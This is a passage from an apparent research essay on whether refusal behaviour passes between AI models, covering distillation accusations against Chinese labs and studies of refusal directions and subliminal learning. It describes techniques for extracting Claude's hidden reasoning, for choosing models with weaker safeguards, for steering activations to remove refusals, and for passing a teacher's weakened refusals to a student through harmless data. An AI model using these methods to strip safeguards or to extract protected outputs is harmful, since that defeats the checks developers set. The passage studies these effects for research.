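These figures don't show how many answers each developer trained on. In most of Zhipu's exchanges, for example, Claude cleaned up text that the company had already collected. The figures also can't simply be added to earlier ones. eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* reports that in June, Anthropic told two US senators about 28.8 million exchanges linked to Alibaba between 22 April and 5 June, which overlaps with the period in the table.

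Anthropic says it identified who ran the February campaigns by matching internet addresses, payment methods and details attached to the requests, in some cases with help from other companies. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. Outsiders can't check those matches without Anthropic's logs.

Three US government agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, made similar accusations in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (September 2026), a joint advisory. They say that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai have extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness, and that distillation is the core of the companies' strategy.

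Some of the advisory's details are inconsistent. The agencies say that DeepSeek distilled several American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. Their list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, months after DeepSeek released R1 and V3. DeepSeek could have used them for later versions of V3, so the agencies may have merged several campaigns into one. Even so, the list doesn't reliably show which American models were used to train which Chinese ones.

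On 30 September, OpenAI accused Moonshot of distilling its models, as Ruberry reported in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026). According to Business Today's *ChatGPT copied to train Kimi AI?*, OpenAI received up to 16,000 requests from more than 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July, all using the same technique to expose its models' hidden reasoning. OpenAI later found similar prompts from more than 15,000 users and linked a core group of them to Moonshot. But Moonshot had released its Kimi K3 model on 16 July, so anything taken during the surge on 24 and 25 July came too late for that release. Even the earliest requests, on 1 July, would have left very little time to use the outputs in Kimi K3.

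Outsiders had little evidence to assess that summer. On the day Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation, OpenAI's president said it was too early to tell whether Moonshot's K3 had learned from OpenAI's outputs, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*. Researchers quoted by Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, objected that nobody had produced evidence for the claims.

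TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accusa Moonshot AI* describes a later outside study that tested K3 itself. When K3 was given 1 percent of a passage of reasoning by Claude Opus 4.8, its reasoning and final answer shifted noticeably towards Claude's style and vocabulary. Some passages of Claude's and GPT's reasoning were up to about a million times easier to extract from K3 than from the next closest model. If the account is accurate, this is stronger evidence than the timing of OpenAI's surge, and it doesn't depend on an American company's logs. However, training on Claude's text by any route could produce these results, and they concern reasoning rather than refusals.

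### What the developers wanted

The accusations are mostly about reasoning traces, the working a model writes out before its final answer. A student model trained on these traces can learn how to solve a problem as well as the solution, so American companies hide or summarise much of the reasoning. According to Anthropic, Alibaba made Claude write its reasoning between tags by adding a fixed instruction to every request, then turned the results into fine-tuning data for Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7.

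Moonshot and DeepSeek reportedly used a more elaborate method. Claude's service returns a coded reference in place of the raw reasoning, which it uses to look up the reasoning later in the conversation. The two companies saved the reference, opened a new session and got Claude to convert it back into text. OpenAI has described a similar trick, in which users copied encrypted reasoning from one conversation into another.

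Neither Anthropic nor the agencies list refusals among the things developers sought, but the agencies do list some skills that are closer to everyday chatbot behaviour than coding is. NSA, CISA and FBI say that DeepSeek also sought legal work, question answering, creative writing and "coach/assistant capabilities", and that Alibaba wanted customer service dialogue. Prompts on those subjects would run into Claude's or GPT's restrictions more often than requests to fix a program would.

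One of the February accusations does concern what a model should avoid. Anthropic says DeepSeek had Claude write "censorship-safe alternatives to politically sensitive queries", such as those about dissidents, party leaders or authoritarianism. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek probably wanted to train its own models to steer conversations away from censored topics. The company gives no examples and doesn't say how many of DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges involved this task, though not all of them can have.

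The wording suggests that Claude rewrote the questions, perhaps turning one about a jailed dissident into one about how criminal appeals work. If Anthropic is right about the purpose, the rule was Chinese even though an American model wrote the text. A researcher who later traced phrasing in DeepSeek's evasions to Claude would therefore be wrong to conclude that the norm was American.

Some developers wanted Claude's judgments as well as its answers. Anthropic reports that DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a set of criteria for use in further training, and that Zhipu and Xiaomi also used it as a judge. If a developer asks Claude which of two replies is more appropriate without defining the term, Claude's idea of what is appropriate will shape the result, even if none of its wording is passed on. That idea will have very little influence if the criteria are about whether a program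 runs. Anthropic doesn't report any criteria about safety.

Anthropic says that Zhipu first tried to distil hacking skills from Claude Fable but gave up because of the model's strong cybersecurity safeguards. Zhipu's staff then switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, whose safeguards they judged to be weaker. A developer that chooses models to distil in this way will collect fewer refusals than ordinary users of American models see.

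Developers could still collect refusals by accident. If one in a thousand of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges contained a refusal, that would be about 151,000 refusals, some 20 times as many as in the preferred answers in HH-RLHF. Alibaba may have thrown most of them out, since a refusal is useless as an example of good programming. The agencies say that Chinese developers have sophisticated systems for checking the quality of the answers they collect. Anthropic says that Claude's safeguards don't transfer to models distilled from it, but gives no refusal rates for such models, so only experiments can settle whether refusals survive distillation.

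### Customers' questions and bought transcripts

Developers have also collected American models' answers to questions from users. According to Anthropic, Moonshot silently forwarded some customers' requests to Claude and presented the replies as Kimi's. It forwarded almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period and saved at least some of the exchanges to train its own models. DeepSeek reportedly did the same with selected users of outside coding tools. Xiaomi answered its customers with its own models, then replayed the conversations through Claude to produce training data.

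Customers' questions are more likely to draw refusals than prompts written to extract coding skills. Xiaomi's users wrote in at least a dozen languages. A Moonshot customer who Anthropic believes was affiliated with the Chinese military uploaded one person's surveillance records and asked whether that person was behaving abnormally. Claude's reply to such a request, whether it helped or refused, could have ended up in a Chinese developer's training data.

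Forwarding also makes these services harder to test. A researcher who sent harmful requests to Kimi during those ten days might have received refusals from Claude itself. Those refusals would have matched Claude's wording even if Kimi had learned nothing from Claude. Researchers can avoid this problem by downloading an open model and running it on their own computers.

Developers can also buy transcripts. Some proxy services record their customers' questions and the American model's replies, usually without telling the customers, and sell the records. Anthropic says that SenseTime bought such transcripts from data vendors and used them in distillation. It also accuses MiniMax of running a proxy service through a shell company with no obvious connection to MiniMax. The service offers only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, not MiniMax's own, and Anthropic infers that MiniMax set it up to collect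 conversations.

Anthropic doesn't say what SenseTime was looking for in the transcripts. A buyer gets whatever the proxy's customers happened to ask, so the transcripts probably resemble ShareGPT more than a set of carefully chosen programming problems. They are also harder to trace. DeepSeek says that it licenses data from outside providers under signed agreements, but Stanford CRFM found no disclosure of who those providers are. Outsiders can't tell whether that data includes anything from American models.

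### Replies and interests

China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the agencies' advisory on 9 September. As Chen and Li reported in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (2026), a spokesperson called the allegations groundless and accused Washington of trying to suppress competition. The spokesperson described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, and promised countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies. Chinese officials had been more accommodating in private meetings in Chengdu in July, according to The Straits Times. They defended distillation as standard practice but said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, though they made no concrete commitments.

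The companies have said much less. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded publicly when TechInformed covered the February accusations. Alibaba hadn't answered a request for comment from the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, when Chen and Zhang (2026) wrote *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* in June. They quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at SenseTime, who called the accusations an attempt to stop competitors from catching up. Anthropic accused SenseTime three months later.

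Neither silence nor a general statement that distillation is normal establishes whether a particular company used fake accounts. Chinese developers do seem to consider the issue unresolved. One person told Reuters that they had recently asked the industry regulator how to distinguish ordinary use of foreign models from organised collection for training.

ByteDance, a large Chinese developer, may have avoided distillation. Stan (2026), in *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*, reports that its founder, Zhang Yiming, barred researchers from distilling rival models and accepted slower progress as a result. ByteDance also isn't among the companies that Anthropic or the agencies named, so its models are a useful comparison. If they refuse the same requests as Qwen and Kimi, in similar words, direct distillation becomes a weaker explanation for the resemblance. The ban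 wouldn't have kept chatbot text on web pages out of ByteDance's training data, though.

The accusers have interests of their own. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and its February post also argues for export controls on chips. Anthropic claims that Chinese progress depends in significant part on capabilities taken from American models, and therefore doesn't show that the controls have failed. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO*, connects the June accusation to the company's plan to go public and its call for government help. The accusation was also awkward for that plan, because investors had to ask how well Anthropic could defend its lead if rivals could copy its models. Fortune (2026) discusses the February claims alongside the $1.5 billion that Anthropic paid to settle a lawsuit over pirated books. The settlement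 is relevant to Anthropic's consistency but not to the accuracy of its logs.

In April, ASIS International reported that a White House memo alleged a deliberate distillation campaign using tens of thousands of proxy accounts. In July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions would be "on the table" for distillation that amounted to theft. US officials think distillation is the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones, but two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that it is one factor alongside engineering, algorithms and data.

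These interests affect what the accusers report. Anthropic and OpenAI sell their models' reasoning and coding abilities, which also worry the government, so the companies describe the copying of those abilities. An American company loses nothing when another developer copies its model's refusals. The accusers would probably leave refusals out even if Chinese developers had collected many of them, so their absence from the accusations is weak evidence that few were copied.

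### Chinese outputs in American models

American developers have also trained on Chinese models' outputs. Thinking Machines Lab, an American start-up, released its first model, Inkling, in July 2026. The company used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate some of the training data, according to The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI CTO Murati's Thinking Machines drops Inkling*. The Indian Express' *What is Thinking Machines’ first AI model ‘Inkling’* says Kimi helped produce early data for the training stages after text prediction. The company says its next model will use only its own data for those stages.

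Thinking Machines didn't need fake accounts to use Kimi K2.5, because it is an open model. The company says Inkling was trained to resist censorship, so it had a reason to watch for Chinese-style avoidance in Kimi's answers. Cursor, an American maker of coding software, built its coding model on Kimi K2.5 itself. Cursor's model therefore started with all of Kimi's behavior, including its refusals, and kept whatever further training didn't change.

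A resemblance between an American model and a Chinese one could therefore have originated in either. The NSA, CISA and FBI say that Moonshot trained Kimi K2, the predecessor of K2.5, on data from GPT-4o. If that's right, a phrase in one of Inkling's refusals could have started at OpenAI, passed through Moonshot in Beijing, and reached Inkling's developer, which is run by OpenAI's former technology chief.

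## Do models refuse before anyone has trained them to?

A model can learn to refuse some requests without training on a chatbot's answers. A base model has only learned to continue text, but people often turn down requests in text, and the model may learn to do the same. Two chatbots could then refuse the same request even if neither developer used the other's outputs. To estimate how much of a Chinese or French model's refusal behavior came from American models, researchers need to know how often its base model would have refused anyway.

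In 2024, researchers put 100 harmful requests to three base models and to a chat version of each. The base models were Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 (half a billion parameters), Google's Gemma 2 (9 billion) and Meta's LLaMA 1 (7 billion). The researchers presented each request as a user's line in a conversation, followed by the start of an assistant's line for the model to complete. They counted a completion as a refusal if it opened with a phrase such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry". The base models refused 48 percent of the requests on average, compared with 90 percent for the chat versions.

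### Before and after ChatGPT

Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2 were trained on text collected after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and many of their refusals read like a chatbot's. All the web pages in LLaMA 1's training data predate the release. It still refused about half of the requests, but its refusals were short and blunt, often with a claim that it didn't understand or couldn't help.

The chat version of LLaMA 1 in this experiment was Vicuna, which was trained on people's ChatGPT conversations. Vicuna refused with long moral explanations. Since Vicuna and the base model share the same pretraining, the lecturing style very probably came from ChatGPT, while at least some of the tendency to refuse was already in the base model.

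The researchers also tried Pythia, an open model trained on the Pile, a collection of text from 2020. It refused only 13 percent of the requests and often produced nonsense. They then added an introduction that described a chat with an AI assistant that gives "helpful, detailed, and polite answers" but didn't mention refusing. With this introduction, Pythia refused every request, although many of its refusals were again claims of inability. A base model's refusal rate evidently depends a great deal on the prompt, so the 48 percent is not a fixed property of these models.

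Later models don't always refuse more, either. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that the base version of Llama 3.1, trained on text up to 2023, refused 21 percent of harmful requests, less than half the rate for LLaMA 1. The two experiments used different requests and layouts, so the drop may not be real, but the results don't support the idea that chatbot text on the web has steadily made base models refuse more.

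### Five possible sources

Web contamination is the most obvious explanation for the chatbot style of Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2. In *Who Put the I in AI?*, Šekrst (2026) tested a related idea on models whose training text is public. The phrase "as an AI language model" never appears in the 383 billion tokens of the Pile. It appears 0.28 times per billion tokens in Dolma, a later collection that does contain chatbot transcripts, and about 2,664 times per billion in the fine-tuning examples for OLMo 2, an open American model.

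Those rates work out to roughly 730 appearances in all of Dolma and 1,700 in the fine-tuning examples. The fine-tuning set is about 4,000 times smaller, so the phrase makes up a far larger share of the text the model trains on at that stage.

Šekrst expected OLMo 2's base model to pick up from the web the chatbot habit of denying feelings, but it didn't. After the words "As an AI language model, I don't have", the base model gave "feelings" a 0.1 percent probability of coming next, and this barely changed over four trillion tokens of pretraining. After supervised fine-tuning, the probability was 25 percent. The base model sometimes spoke as an AI, but 74 percent of those cases came from prompts that asked it to continue a story about a chatbot. It had learned to write a chatbot character but didn't adopt the character by default. The conversation layout in the 2024 experiment may have had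 the same effect as those stories, leading Qwen and Gemma to imitate a chatbot described in their training data.

Šekrst's phrases concern consciousness, but there is similar evidence about harmful requests. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, found that the base version of OLMo 2 refused few of 60 harmful prompts, while four later versions refused nearly all of them. Nguyen (2026), in *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn*, found that base models had little or no preference for harmless tasks over harmful ones, and that the preference appeared in later training across several model families.

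A small amount of chatbot text on the web therefore doesn't seem to be enough to make a model refuse reliably. But the OLMo results come from models of about a billion parameters, and Dolma only approximates OLMo 2's training data. Other developers' web data may also contain much more chatbot text. DeepSeek reported finding many answers generated by OpenAI models in its own.

Instruction data is a better explanation for Qwen. Alibaba's report on Qwen2 says that the company mixed "high-quality multi-task instruction data" into pretraining, as it had for earlier Qwen models, and used Qwen models to write some of the text. The 2024 experiment also suggests that Qwen 1.5 was trained on such data. Its base version easily handled the special formatting of its chat version, while Gemma 2's base version mostly repeated the instruction or produced nonsense when given Gemma's formatting. Alibaba had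 probably already trained Qwen 1.5 on examples of assistant answers, so calling it a base model is a little misleading. If some of those examples came from an American model, Qwen could have inherited refusals before fine-tuning began.

Filtering a model's pretraining text could make it refuse more often by removing examples of compliance. Google says it filtered Gemma 2's pretraining text to reduce "unwanted or unsafe utterances". Suppose 100 web pages contain a harmful request, which someone fulfils on 60 pages and refuses on 40. If a filter deletes 30 of the 60 pages, the share of refusals rises from 40 percent to 57 percent. This effect is plausible for Gemma, but the 2024 experiment included no comparison of filtered and unfiltered versions of the same model.

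Developers can also add refusals to pretraining data on purpose. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, turned harmful web pages into dialogues in which an assistant politely declines, explains why and sometimes suggests an alternative. They also filtered their text with a classifier trained on 10,000 examples labelled by GPT-4. With these and other changes, attempts to get harmful answers succeeded 8.4 percent of the time, down from 38.8 percent. The refusal dialogues are public, so a developer in any country can add them to its own pretraining data.

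The resulting model, SafeLM, also over-refuses. According to *Beyond Safe Data* (2026), it declined to write about a trip to Japan in a Shakespearean style because the style was "not appropriate", and refused to design a diaper advertisement because it wouldn't help with anything about children's products. If a foreign base model refused the diaper advertisement for the same reason, shared pretraining data would be a plausible cause.

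LLaMA 1 and Pythia most likely learned to refuse from ordinary human writing. The 2024 researchers' best guess was that people online very often say they can't help because they don't know how. Šekrst's counts from the Pile are consistent with this, with "I don't have time" appearing 226 times per billion tokens and "I don't have access" 72 times. Such sentences could teach a model to say it can't do something, even if its training data contained no chatbot text.

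The role a base model is given also affects whether it refuses. Human assistants do turn down criminal orders, so a refusal is a plausible continuation of an assistant's dialogue. One commenter on the experiment suggested that a base model would probably refuse less often if it were writing a henchman's lines. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) found some support for this in base versions of Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. When the researchers pushed those models towards the internal pattern associated with the chatbot persona, the models tended to describe themselves as helpful people. The persona's association with being an AI seems to come mostly from later training.

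The remaining explanation is that LLaMA 1 was less capable. It sometimes repeated the instruction, and a model that handles a request badly might well follow it with a claim not to understand it. Size alone can't explain the difference in style, because Qwen 1.5 was 14 times smaller than LLaMA 1 and still sounded like a chatbot. Newer training methods and better data could have made up for Qwen's smaller size, though, and the experiment didn't separate their effect from that of ChatGPT text.

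Models trained only on old books could help to settle this. *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) describes a model trained on 1.56 billion tokens of Classical Chinese histories, scriptures and poems. It didn't decline questions it couldn't answer, which the paper attributes to the lack of training on human feedback. But LLaMA 1 and Pythia refused without such training, so the difference may come from the text the models were trained on. Histories and poems probably contain few examples of someone telling a customer that they can't help.

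English models of this kind are now much larger. *Introducing talkie* presents one with 13 billion parameters, trained on 260 billion tokens of text from before 1931, and *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) lists others with cut-off dates as early as 1875. Researchers could give the base version of such a model a scene in which a customer asks a chemist's assistant for an untraceable poison. If the assistant refused, the refusal couldn't have come from ChatGPT. A chat version wouldn't support that conclusion, because modern examples may have shaped it.

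### The refusal direction

Researchers can also find out what fine-tuning adds by comparing what happens inside the base and chat versions of a model. As a model reads a request, it represents each token as a list of thousands of numbers, called activations. Researchers average these lists over many harmful requests, do the same for harmless ones, and subtract the second average from the first. If the lists had only two numbers and the averages were (3, 1) and (1, 1), the difference would be (2, 0). This difference is called the refusal direction, because adding it to a chat model's activations makes the model refuse more, even when the request is harmless.

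The 2024 researchers took refusal directions from the chat versions of Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2 and added them to the base versions, which then refused more than 88 percent of harmful requests. They concluded that fine-tuning had strengthened a refusal mechanism those base models already had. The directions transferred less well between LLaMA 1 and Vicuna, so fine-tuning may have changed more in that case. Chatbot text in the newer models' pretraining data could explain the contrast, but so could other differences between the models.

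Du and colleagues tested the reverse transfer. They took a direction from each base model, added it to the chat version, and measured how many harmless requests the chat version then refused.

| Chat model | Nothing added | Its own direction added | Base model's direction added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 100% | 8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2% | 75% | 9% |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B | 3% | 68% | 27% |

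The base models' directions had much less effect. A direction separating true statements from false ones carried over from base to chat versions almost perfectly, so the method did not fail in general. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) found directions for several traits such as sycophancy within the first 0.22 percent of OLMo 3's pretraining, and these also worked on the finished chat model.

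The two sets of results are compatible. A base model may be able to refuse when given a strong signal from its chat version, but rarely produce that signal itself. In a model that refuses only a fifth of harmful requests, the difference between the two averages may mostly reflect the harmful subject matter. On this reading, pretraining gives a model the ability to refuse, and the model learns much of when to use it from fine-tuning. American answers could therefore still have a large influence on what a foreign model refuses.

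Describing refusal as a single direction is also a simplification. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found different directions for different kinds of refusal, although adding any of them raised refusal rates to a similar degree. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) found that refusals due to missing knowledge and refusals on safety grounds share a commitment to declining before they diverge. LLaMA 1's claims of inability may therefore be more closely related to a chatbot's moral refusals than they sound. Fine-tuning on ChatGPT's answers could have added new reasons and wording to an existing tendency to decline.

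### From English to other languages

Many of the safety datasets and chatbot answers available to developers are in English, but their customers may write in Korean or Arabic. In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) investigated whether a model uses the same refusal direction in different languages. They machine-translated English prompts into 13 other languages, with 572 harmful test prompts in each, and tested chat versions of Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2. An automatic judge assessed the answers after they were translated back into English.

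Adding the English direction made the models refuse more in the other languages too. Gemma 2's compliance with harmful requests fell to zero in most languages. In Yoruba, a West African language in which all three models usually complied, its compliance fell from 58 to 28 percent. Directions taken from German and Thai prompts worked about as well as the English one, and the directions for different languages were roughly parallel.

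This suggests how refusal training in English could affect a model's answers in other languages. Suppose a company in Seoul fine-tunes a model only on English refusals. If the training strengthens a path from recognising harm to refusing that is shared across languages, a harmful request in Korean can trigger the same refusal.

The weak point is recognizing which requests are harmful. Wang and colleagues measured how cleanly each model's activations separated harmful from harmless requests, where 1 is the best possible score. Llama 3.1 scored 0.50 in English but only 0.22 to 0.24 in German, Thai and Chinese. This separation doesn't fully explain compliance, since Llama scored 0.32 in Yoruba, higher than in those three languages, but still complied with 83 percent of harmful requests.

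Qwen's results are the most interesting for the question of inheritance. Qwen, Alibaba's model, complied with 9.6 percent of the harmful requests in English and 14.9 percent in Chinese, and it separated harmful from harmless requests about twice as well in English. If its refusals came mainly from Chinese examples, we would expect it to do better in Chinese. But the prompts were originally written in English, and translation may have made the Chinese versions less clear. Qwen may also have learned from more English text overall.

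A shared direction can't show which language the model learned to refuse in. All three models had been through safety training, possibly in several languages, and the success of the Thai direction suggests that safety training in Chinese could affect English answers just as easily. Wang and colleagues also caution that their findings may not extend to languages with very little training data.

The prompts were all plainly harmful requests, so the results don't show whether American thresholds for refusal transfer along with the refusal direction. Researchers could test this by fine-tuning a model on English examples that treat mocking a head of state as harmless, then asking it in Thai for a verse mocking the king.

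## Does training on another model's answers carry its refusals across?

A student model can learn to refuse if some of the teacher's answers it trains on are refusals. It is much less likely to learn this from answers about finance or Python, the kind that American companies say Chinese developers mostly collected.

### What fine-tuning on answers teaches

When a developer fine-tunes a student on a teacher's answers, the training software tries to reduce a number called the loss, which is high when the student predicts the teacher's text badly. For a request x and an answer made up of the tokens y₁ to yₙ, the loss is:

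L = −[ln q(y₁ | x) + ln q(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + ln q(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)]

Here q is the probability the student assigns to each token, given the request and the earlier tokens. Training reduces L by raising those probabilities. If the teacher's answer begins with "I'm" and the student gave that token a 5 percent chance, the token adds 3.0 to the loss. Once training has raised the chance to 80 percent, it adds only 0.2. Tokens that were already likely add very little, so training changes the student most where the teacher's answer contains tokens the student was unlikely to produce. A refusal therefore has a large effect on a base model that rarely refuses.

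Suppose a developer collects 50,000 answers from an American model to train a student model. The American model refused 450 harmful requests and helped with another 100. It also refused 50 harmless requests, so refusals make up 1 percent of the set. In the training data, a refusal follows 82 percent of the harmful requests but only 50 of the 49,450 harmless ones. From this, the student can learn which subjects the teacher declines, roughly where the threshold lies, and how refusals are worded. It can also learn to over-refuse. It learns little about subjects that didn't come up in the requests. Because the set has only one reply to each request, the student also can't learn whether the teacher would refuse a given request every time or only sometimes.

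Now suppose the developer deletes the 500 refusals, along with the requests that prompted them, and trains on the remaining 49,500 answers. The student has no refusals to imitate, and the 100 harmful requests left in the data all receive help, so filtering can teach the student to comply with such requests. The student can still learn the teacher's tone, its warnings, its habit of recommending a doctor, and which requests it treats as harmless enough to answer. If the developer's filter only searches for phrases such as "I can't help", it will miss many partial refusals.

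### Students of ChatGPT

In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-2 and two sizes of LLaMA to imitate ChatGPT. They used about 50,000 conversations from ShareGPT, after removing duplicates and any not in English. They added about 27,000 ChatGPT answers from a research dataset and 10,000 examples from Discord servers.

The students copied ChatGPT's style closely. When ChatGPT answered a question with a list, the original LLaMA also used a list 13 percent of the time. The most heavily trained student did so 81 percent of the time, nearly as often as a second answer from ChatGPT itself (83 percent). The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57 to 98 percent, the same as for ChatGPT.

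The students also became less toxic as they trained on more of ChatGPT's answers. The researchers measured this with RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of text openings that can lead a model to write something offensive. They concluded that the students had inherited ChatGPT's safety behaviour and learned to abstain in a similar way.

This is good evidence that a teacher's manner passes to its students, but weaker evidence that its refusals do. A model can avoid a toxic continuation by writing something polite, without refusing. The researchers also didn't train a student on polite answers written by people, which might have lowered toxicity just as much. Vicuna's habit of lecturing users, which its base model lacked, is more direct evidence that the wording of refusals can come from ChatGPT.

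Knowledge transferred much less easily. The smaller LLaMA model answered 17 percent of a set of factual questions correctly before this training and 10 percent afterwards, compared with 31 percent for ChatGPT. A student should learn the wording of a refusal quickly, because wording is a matter of style. The threshold for refusing is harder to learn, because the student has to recognise the same harms as the teacher. A weak base model may copy the apology but use it on the wrong requests.

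Developers can also pass on refusals deliberately, with very few examples. In *SafeSteer*, Li, An and colleagues (2026) added a refusal direction to a model's activations to make a teacher that refused everything. The student, an unmodified copy of the same model, wrote its own replies to 100 harmful requests from the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset, and training moved its probabilities for 50 refusal-related tokens towards the teacher's.

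With Qwen2.5-7B as the student, average compliance across seven sets of harmful requests fell from 4.6 to 1.5 percent. With Llama-3-8B, it fell only from 3.8 to 3.5 percent. The Qwen student kept nearly all of its ability on ordinary tasks, so although its teacher refused everything, it evidently learned to refuse only the kind of request it had trained on. The 500 refusals in the example above might therefore be plenty, although SafeSteer used the teacher's probabilities, which carry more information than text, and its students could already refuse.

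### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A student model can sometimes acquire a teacher's trait from data unrelated to that trait, an effect Cloud and colleagues named subliminal learning in 2025. If this effect applied to refusals in general, a developer could remove every refusal from its training data and still end up with a model that follows American refusal norms.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the original experiment. The researchers told a teacher model that it was obsessed with, for example, cats, and had it continue sequences of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". The data never mentioned cats. They then fine-tuned a student model on the numbers and asked about its favourite animal. The student sometimes chose cats, and could answer in character, with "Purrfect!" The effect appeared reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and in Qwen2.5-7B.

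A toy model with two weights illustrates how this can happen. Its output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and the teacher and student both start with the weights (1, 1). Raising the teacher's second weight to 2 gives it a trait. For the input (1, 1), the teacher now outputs 3 and the student outputs 2. Ordinary training on that one example raises both of the student's weights equally until they reach (1.5, 1.5), where the student also outputs 3. Its second weight is now halfway to the teacher's, although the example never tested the trait by itself. If the trait depended on different weights in the student, the student could have matched the output without acquiring the trait.

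Cloud and colleagues supported this idea with a mathematical argument that, under suitable conditions, training on a teacher's outputs moves a student with the same starting weights in the teacher's direction (described by Tang, Anand and Paulo in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, 2026). *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) offers a related explanation, in which a liking for cats changes a model's choice of numbers more or less arbitrarily, so only a model with very similar internals would connect those numbers with cats. This would also explain why shuffling the numbers destroys the effect.

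Claude, an American model, and Qwen, a Chinese one, start from different weights. If inheritance required the student and teacher to share a starting model, Claude's number sequences could never change what Qwen refuses.

Several experiments suggest that traits don't cross between unrelated models. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tested whether preferences for cats, dogs and tigers would pass between OLMo and Qwen models. With an OLMo teacher, the Qwen student chose cats in 1.2 percent of answers, down from 2.0 percent before training, and it also chose dogs and tigers less often. Transfer from Qwen to OLMo failed as well.

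*Beyond Owls* (2026) found the same with a skill instead of a preference, and with ordinary text instead of numbers. Its teacher, a Qwen model that counted letters with 97.6 percent accuracy, wrote answers to unrelated instructions from the Alpaca data. A student that started as the same Qwen model improved at counting letters after training on these answers. A student based on Nemotron, a different model, scored 9.5 percent, about the same as the 9.3 percent it scored when trained on an ordinary teacher's answers. Nemotron could learn the skill, since direct training raised its score to 80.9 percent.

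Other researchers have found weak transfer between different models. Tang and colleagues ran thousands of trials with small models and counted how often a student's preference for an animal exceeded that of every comparison student. This happened in 97 percent of trials when the teacher and student started as the same model, with a typical gain of 35 percentage points, but in only 14 percent when one was from the Pythia family and the other from OLMo, with a typical gain of 2.5 points. An experiment with three animals could easily miss an effect that small and inconsistent.

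*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) used far more data, training a Llama and a Qwen student on the same million number sequences from a Qwen teacher with a preference for cats. The Llama student went from never choosing cats in 1,000 answers to choosing them in a few percent, while the Qwen student chose them in 57 to 80 percent. The effect therefore doesn't require a shared starting model, but it is much smaller without one. The paper also cites earlier findings that traits pass between model families more readily through ordinary language, which is closer to what developers collect, than through numbers.

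### When the training text contains no refusals

Results about cats and letter-counting may not hold for refusals. In *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) tested whether a teacher's reduced tendency to refuse passes to a student. They weakened the teacher's refusals by subtracting a refusal direction from its activations, had it answer up to 1,000 harmless prompts, and trained a student that started as the same model on those answers. For comparison, they trained another student on the unmodified teacher's answers to the same prompts.

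They measured how much of the change in the teacher reached the student:

τ = (student's compliance − comparison student's compliance) / (weakened teacher's compliance − original teacher's compliance)

A τ of 0 means none of the teacher's change passed to the student, and a τ of 1 means all of it did. At the strongest setting, the Qwen2.5-7B teacher complied with 92 percent of harmful requests, up from 4 percent. Its student complied with 60 percent and the comparison student with 6 percent. That gives τ = (60 − 6) / (92 − 4), or 0.61. Llama-2-7B was more resistant. When its teacher complied with 45 percent of requests, its student complied with 5 percent, and τ never exceeded about a third at any setting strong enough to give a reliable measurement.

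A student model can thus learn its teacher's readiness to refuse from the teacher's answers to harmless questions. The result doesn't show that Claude's refusals could reach Qwen in the same way, because each student here was a copy of its teacher. It is more relevant to a developer that trains a new version of a model on answers from a modified copy of the old one.

In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) looked for a similar effect across model families. They trained some teachers to accept risks to people and others to avoid them, then had all the teachers answer science and engineering questions. They kept only the questions that every version of a teacher could answer correctly, so the training data contained no harmful requests or refusals. The students were a Qwen model, a Mistral model and IBM's Granite.

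The researchers then presented each student with scenarios in which an AI agent could pursue its goal or avoid a stated risk of harm to people. Granite chose to avoid harm in 52 percent of scenarios after learning from the cautious Qwen teacher and in 28 percent after learning from the reckless one. The Qwen student's figures were 59 and 31 percent. Teachers based on a Mistral model had weaker and less consistent effects.

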